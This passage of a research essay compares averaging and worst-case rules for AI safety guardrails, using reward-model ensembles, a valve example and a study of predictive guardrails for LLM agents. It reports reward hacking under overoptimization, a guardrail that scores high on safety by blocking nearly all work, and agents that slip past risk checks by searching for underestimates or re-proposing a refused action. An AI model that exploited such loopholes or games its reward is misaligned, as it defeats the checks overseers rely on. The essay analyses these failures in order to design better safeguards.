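The make-up of the group of reward models mattered about as much as the rule for combining their scores. For summaries with the largest reward models, five models that came from different original language models won 88.3 percent of the time with the minimum, while five that shared an original language model won 87.3 percent with the mean. On dialogues, the first combination won 79.2 percent of the time and the second won 80.5 percent.

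The reinforcement-learning results were also inconclusive. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean with two other rules, including the mean minus one standard deviation, but gave no figures for the minimum. With the largest reward models and the weakest penalty for drift, summaries scored 2.37 using the mean and 2.40 using the mean minus one standard deviation, compared with 1.73 using a single reward model. With the smallest reward models and a somewhat stronger penalty, dialogues scored 1.22 using the mean and 0.64 using the mean minus one standard deviation, compared with −0.35 using a single reward model.

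Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree about the minimum. One is how hard the system searches for high scores. A standard measure of how far best-of-n sampling moves the answers away from the original language model is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which is 8.4 for n = 12,500 but only 3.2 for n = 64. A longer search has more chances to find an answer that one reward model wildly overrates, the error the minimum guards against. The label noise that Coste and colleagues added, and their smaller reward models, would also favour the minimum. These explanations are guesses, because neither study varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups.

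Both studies measure the average quality of many answers, so neither tests protection against rare disasters. A rule that gave up a little quality everywhere to avoid one terrible answer in a million would look worse. The five reward models also have equal weights and no plausibility threshold, and a different random seed is a crude substitute for a different hypothesis with its own posterior weight. The studies do test whether a search for high scores exploits the mean more than the minimum. Coste and colleagues found that it can, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that under milder pressure the minimum usually loses more quality than it gains.

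### Merging the models instead of comparing them

Later work has focused heavily on the extra memory and computation needed to run several reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes an attempt to avoid this by measuring uncertainty in a way that works with any single reward model.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes several other approaches. Some researchers give a single network several small output layers, so that the reward models share most of their parameters. Others average the parameters of separately trained reward models to produce one. This saves computation but leaves only one score, so it is impossible to take a minimum or see whether the original models disagreed. A more recent approach, a "mixture of experts", uses a network that selects which specialised parts to use for each prompt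 and how to combine them. This weighted combination is closer to averaging than to the worst-case rule, except that the weights depend on the prompt.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways in which training went wrong even with the more varied groups of reward models. In the human preference data for dialogues, about 8 percent of answers were lists, and people preferred them no more often than other answers. After training on the mean of five reward models, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. In a third task, which rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because summaries with fewer claims have fewer chances to contain errors.

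In each case all five reward models made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a language model's answers far from anything in the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Uncertainty measured by disagreement is then low, so the variance penalty is close to zero. Taking the minimum score also fails, because it helps only if at least one of the five models does not overrate the answer.

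## What protection remains when the assumptions fail

Mistakes that all the hypotheses share can make both kinds of harm estimate unreliable, because the calibration of the posterior average and the guarantee for the worst-case rule assume that the true hypothesis is among those considered. Both results also assume an exact posterior, which a real guardrail would not have. Neither limits the harm from a long series of actions.

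### When the true hypothesis is not on the list

Bengio and colleagues note that if the true hypothesis is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior weight moves to the hypotheses closest to it. The closest hypotheses are those with the lowest relative entropy, the average amount by which a hypothesis's log-probability for an observation falls short of the true one's. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the same result for any finite list of hypotheses with a single closest member.

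This measure depends only on observations, so the closest hypothesis can still be badly wrong about harm. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes the effect of a false model on the quantities people care about as ranging "from non-existent to profound".

Suppose that a sound repair produces abnormal pressure readings 10 percent of the time and a failed repair 20 percent of the time. The repair is sound, but the pipe next to valve A has a crack that is not on the engineers' list, so opening the valve causes a leak with probability 0.60. The weight moves towards the failed repair, h₄, if the crack produces abnormal readings more than about 14.5 percent of the time, and towards the sound repair if it produces them less often. The table gives the typical outcome for two cracks, starting from the usual weights, with α = 0.01 and C = 0.05.

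| Abnormal readings caused by the crack | Averaging guardrail | Worst-case guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 17 percent | Allows A for about 30 readings, then refuses | Refuses A throughout |
| 12 percent | Allows A throughout | Refuses A for about 55 readings, then allows it |

With the 17 percent crack, h₄ is the wrong explanation but still leads to a useful warning, and both estimates end up near 0.90. With the 12 percent crack, the data gradually rule out h₄, the only hypothesis that would have led to a warning. A threshold of one in a million would keep h₄ in the plausible set for about 500 readings instead of 55. The worst-case rule therefore gives more protection in both cases, but only temporarily in the second.

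Ville's inequality still gives some protection to a hypothesis that is only approximately right. If the real process never gives a sequence of readings more than c times the probability that h₄ gives it, the chance that the weight of h₄ falls below δ times its prior is at most c × δ. With the 12 percent crack, each reading can multiply c by at most 0.88 ÷ 0.80 = 1.1. After ten readings c is at most 2.6, and the limit on the failure probability has risen from 5 to 13 percent. After 32 readings the limit exceeds 100 percent and is useless. If h₄ were exactly right about the readings and wrong only about the cause of the danger, c would stay at 1 and h₄ would keep its full protection.

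Estimates can be less reliable when the list of hypotheses is longer. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a result by Grünwald and Langford in which an infinite list contains so many bad hypotheses that one of them always has most of the posterior weight, although which one keeps changing. Neither an average nor a maximum over the heaviest hypotheses is reliable in that case.

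### Whether the guarantee is circular

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note from July 2026, argues that the guarantee for the worst-case rule is circular. To know that the list contains the true hypothesis, designers would have to check that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible. If they could check that, they would hardly need the guarantee. It adds that there is "no graceful degradation" when the assumption fails. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its ban on AI-written posts, but the objection still deserves an answer.

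A list of hypotheses can contain the true one without anybody knowing which it is. Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and argue that this is general enough to express every known scientific model. In his 2024 essay, Bengio sets a weaker requirement and would accept the best hypothesis that a human could put together from existing theories. These arguments make it plausible that a good hypothesis is on the list, but they don't show that its prior is large enough for the chosen α.

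Engineers can also test their list of hypotheses against the data without knowing the truth. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends such checks because a posterior only compares the hypotheses with one another. With the 12 percent crack, about 240 of 2,000 readings would be abnormal, compared with 200 expected from a sound repair and 400 from a failed one. The standard deviation is about 13, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 40, and the engineers would know that something was missing from their list. But if the crack affected the readings only in freezing weather, a record from warmer days would pass the test. The objection holds for dangers that leave no trace in the data, and it applies equally to averaging, which needs a good prior to be calibrated.

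Some methods do not require any of the hypotheses to be true. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PAC-Bayes bounds, which certify the average performance of a posterior over policies even if none of the policies is the best possible one. These bounds are typically looser than those that assume the right model is available. Because they concern average performance, they support posterior averaging more than the worst-case rule.

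*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) instead takes the worst case over all distributions within a relative entropy of ε from each hypothesis. If ε is large enough, the estimate does not end up too low in the long run, even with a false model. At ε = 0.05, the estimated probability of harm under h₁ rises from 0.001 to 0.023 for a sound valve A and from 0.04 to about 0.115 for valve B, so a guardrail with a tolerance of 0.05 would refuse B. Raising the estimate under h₁ to the crack's real risk of 0.60 would require an ε of about 3.5. At that value the estimate for B is 1, so an allowance for unknown errors large enough to cover the crack would stop the plant.

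*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that nobody can guarantee a prior includes the true environment, because nobody knows what that environment is. It proposes a more radical alternative, infra-Bayesianism, which uses hypotheses that may describe only part of the environment and assumes the worst about the rest.

### What a neural network can get wrong

One of Bengio's co-authors introduced his August 2024 post to an online forum and agreed with the expected objection that obtaining the posterior is the hard part. The co-author described the aim as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

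Bengio's February 2024 essay sorts the errors of a neural network that approximates the posterior into three kinds. The network can miss a plausible hypothesis, include a spurious one, or give the right hypotheses slightly wrong weights. The valve example shows how each error affects the two estimates.

| Error in the network's posterior | Action | Average | Worst case at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
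| None | A | 0.0287 | 0.90 |
| Failed repair missing | A | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| Failed repair has weight 0.02 instead of 0.03 | A | 0.0197 | 0.90 |
| Failed repair has weight 0.009 instead of 0.03 | A | 0.0098 | 0.005 |
| None | B | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Spurious hypothesis with weight 0.01 and harm probability 0.90 | B | 0.0486 | 0.90 |

Both rules fail when a hypothesis is missing, and the gap is hard to detect because the network never samples hypotheses to which it assigns almost no probability. Bengio suggests also drawing hypotheses from a second, more exploratory model, and training the network on every theory in the scientific literature. The network might then miss only theories that humans have also missed.

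Errors in the weights affect the average gradually. If the network puts 1 percentage point of weight on the wrong hypotheses, the average changes by at most 0.01. The worst-case estimate does not change until a hypothesis crosses the threshold, and then it can jump from 0.90 to 0.005. At the plant, the network can understate the weight of the failed repair by a factor of almost three before that hypothesis falls below the threshold. Setting the threshold well below the weights of the hypotheses that matter therefore leaves room for error.

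A spurious hypothesis that predicts harm only makes the guardrail refuse too much, but one that predicts safety can let dangerous actions through. If spurious hypotheses that predict safety took half the posterior weight, the average for A would fall to about 0.014. The failed repair would keep a weight of 0.015, and the worst-case estimate would stay at 0.90. If those hypotheses took 70 percent, the failed repair's weight would drop to 0.009, too low for the plausible set.

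### How well current systems predict harm

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tests guardrails that use a language model to predict the consequences of an agent's next action. It covers office-style digital tasks, where an agent can break rules about access and privacy, and simulated household tasks, where it can cause accidents. Each agent worked without predictions, with a predictor it could choose to consult, or with a required check that blocked risky actions and asked for a revised one. The table compares agents without predictions to agents with the required check. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the household figures are the percentage of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe.

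| Agent | Digital safety, no check | Digital safety, check | Digital completion, no check | Digital completion, check | Household safe success, no check | Household safe success, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

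The required check improved digital safety for all four agents but household safety for only one. It used about 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. When consultation was optional, digital safety fell for Qwen and GLM. In one case, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report, got a risk score of zero and filed it, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

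Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead for digital tasks and three for household tasks. Many predictors had high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. This is possible because most actions are safe. A predictor that catches only 2 of the 5 risky actions among 100 is still right 97 percent of the time if it raises no false alarms. Several models missed more risks when predicting beyond the current action, although their performance did not decline steadily, and one model trained to simulate such environments still performed fairly well.

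More accurate predictions of the next step may not be enough to prevent violations. In one test, the researchers replaced Qwen's predictor with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment that ran each proposed action and reported what happened. Digital safety was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with the predictor. The remaining violations could come from later steps, which checking one action does not cover.

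None of these guardrails averaged over weighted hypotheses or took the worst plausible one, so the results don't favour either rule. The agents were also older or lighter models than the strongest available in November 2026. The missed risks still matter for both rules, as did the errors shared by all five reward models.

### Many small risks

Small risks add up over a long series of actions, as they did in the bandit simulation, even if the estimate for each action is perfect. Valve B passes both guardrails at a tolerance of 0.05 every time, but a plant that opened it 25 times would have a 64 percent chance of at least one leak.

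To limit the probability of harm over a whole deployment, a guardrail can add up its estimates for each action and stop before the total exceeds a set limit, such as 0.05. This works because the probability of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each action. With averaging, the probability of any harm is then at most 0.05 over worlds drawn from the prior. With the worst-case rule, it is at most δ plus the limit, or 0.10 when δ = 0.05, whichever hypothesis is true, provided that α is low enough.

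Averaging uses such a budget more efficiently because its estimates fall as experience accumulates. For valve A, the average drops from 0.0287 to 0.0045 after one opening without a leak and to 0.0020 after two. A budget of 0.05 therefore covers eleven openings of A, compared with one of B. The worst-case rule never allows the first opening of A, so it never produces this evidence.

A system that runs for years would need a new budget for each period, and somebody would have to decide how much risk each period may add.

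### When refusing is dangerous

Suppose that valve B is out of service and that keeping A shut builds up pressure and bursts a pipe with probability 0.10 under every hypothesis. Keeping A shut at all 10,000 plants would burst about 1,000 pipes, while opening it at all of them would cause about 287 leaks. If the guardrail compares the two options, averaging favors opening A. The worst-case rule still keeps A shut, because it puts the probability of a leak from opening A at 0.90, which is higher than the 0.10 probability of a burst.

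An unlikely hypothesis can also decide the worst-case comparison. If the engineers add a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 under which a blocked relief line makes refusing harmful with probability 0.95, the worst-case estimate for refusing rises to 0.95 and the rule selects opening A. The average risk of refusing rises only from 0.10 to about 0.11. When both options have plausible disasters, the worst-case rule compares the probability of harm under each option's worst hypothesis, regardless of how likely those hypotheses are.

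Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that a system that takes actions needs a conservative default action or policy for when a proposal looks too risky. At the plant, this might be a slow shutdown that starts well before the pressure is dangerous. The worst-case rule works well for choosing this default in advance, since the designers want it to be safe under every plausible hypothesis.

A high safety score can hide how much work a guardrail prevents. In one test, Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictor's classifications, so that the guardrail blocked actions classified as safe and allowed those classified as risky. Qwen's digital safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and completed 4.7 percent of the work. An agent that does very little breaks few rules. This is harmless in a test, but it can cause harm in a plant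 where somebody has to control the pressure.

### An agent that looks for underestimates

When a neural network supplies the estimates, the worst-case guarantee offers less protection against an agent that searches for underestimates. In an August 2024 post, Bengio lists this among the open problems and asks how designers can be sure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

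The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper weights queries by how often they come up, and Bengio and colleagues accept that any given predictor may still be overconfident on some rare ones. An agent whose reward depends on getting actions approved can make those rare queries common. If a guardrail wrongly clears one dangerous proposal in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different dangerous proposals has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

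The worst-case rule is in one respect harder for a dangerous action to pass, because the network must underrate the danger under every plausible hypothesis, whereas a low average can hide one hypothesis that the network judged correctly. This advantage disappears if the same mistake affects all the hypotheses. Bengio's 2024 essay proposes using one network both to suggest actions and to check them, so that a hypothesis missing from the check would also be missing from the suggestions. The agent would then not know about a danger that the guardrail had overlooked, but it could still run into that danger by accident while searching for high rewards.

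An agent can get past a guardrail without bad intentions by proposing a refused action again. In a household run described by Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, which the simulation did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water and failed the safety check. Given the same score, either rule would have refused at a tolerance of 0.05. The designers could also have kept a refused action blocked until the situation changed, which would have prevented the pour because the strip was still live.
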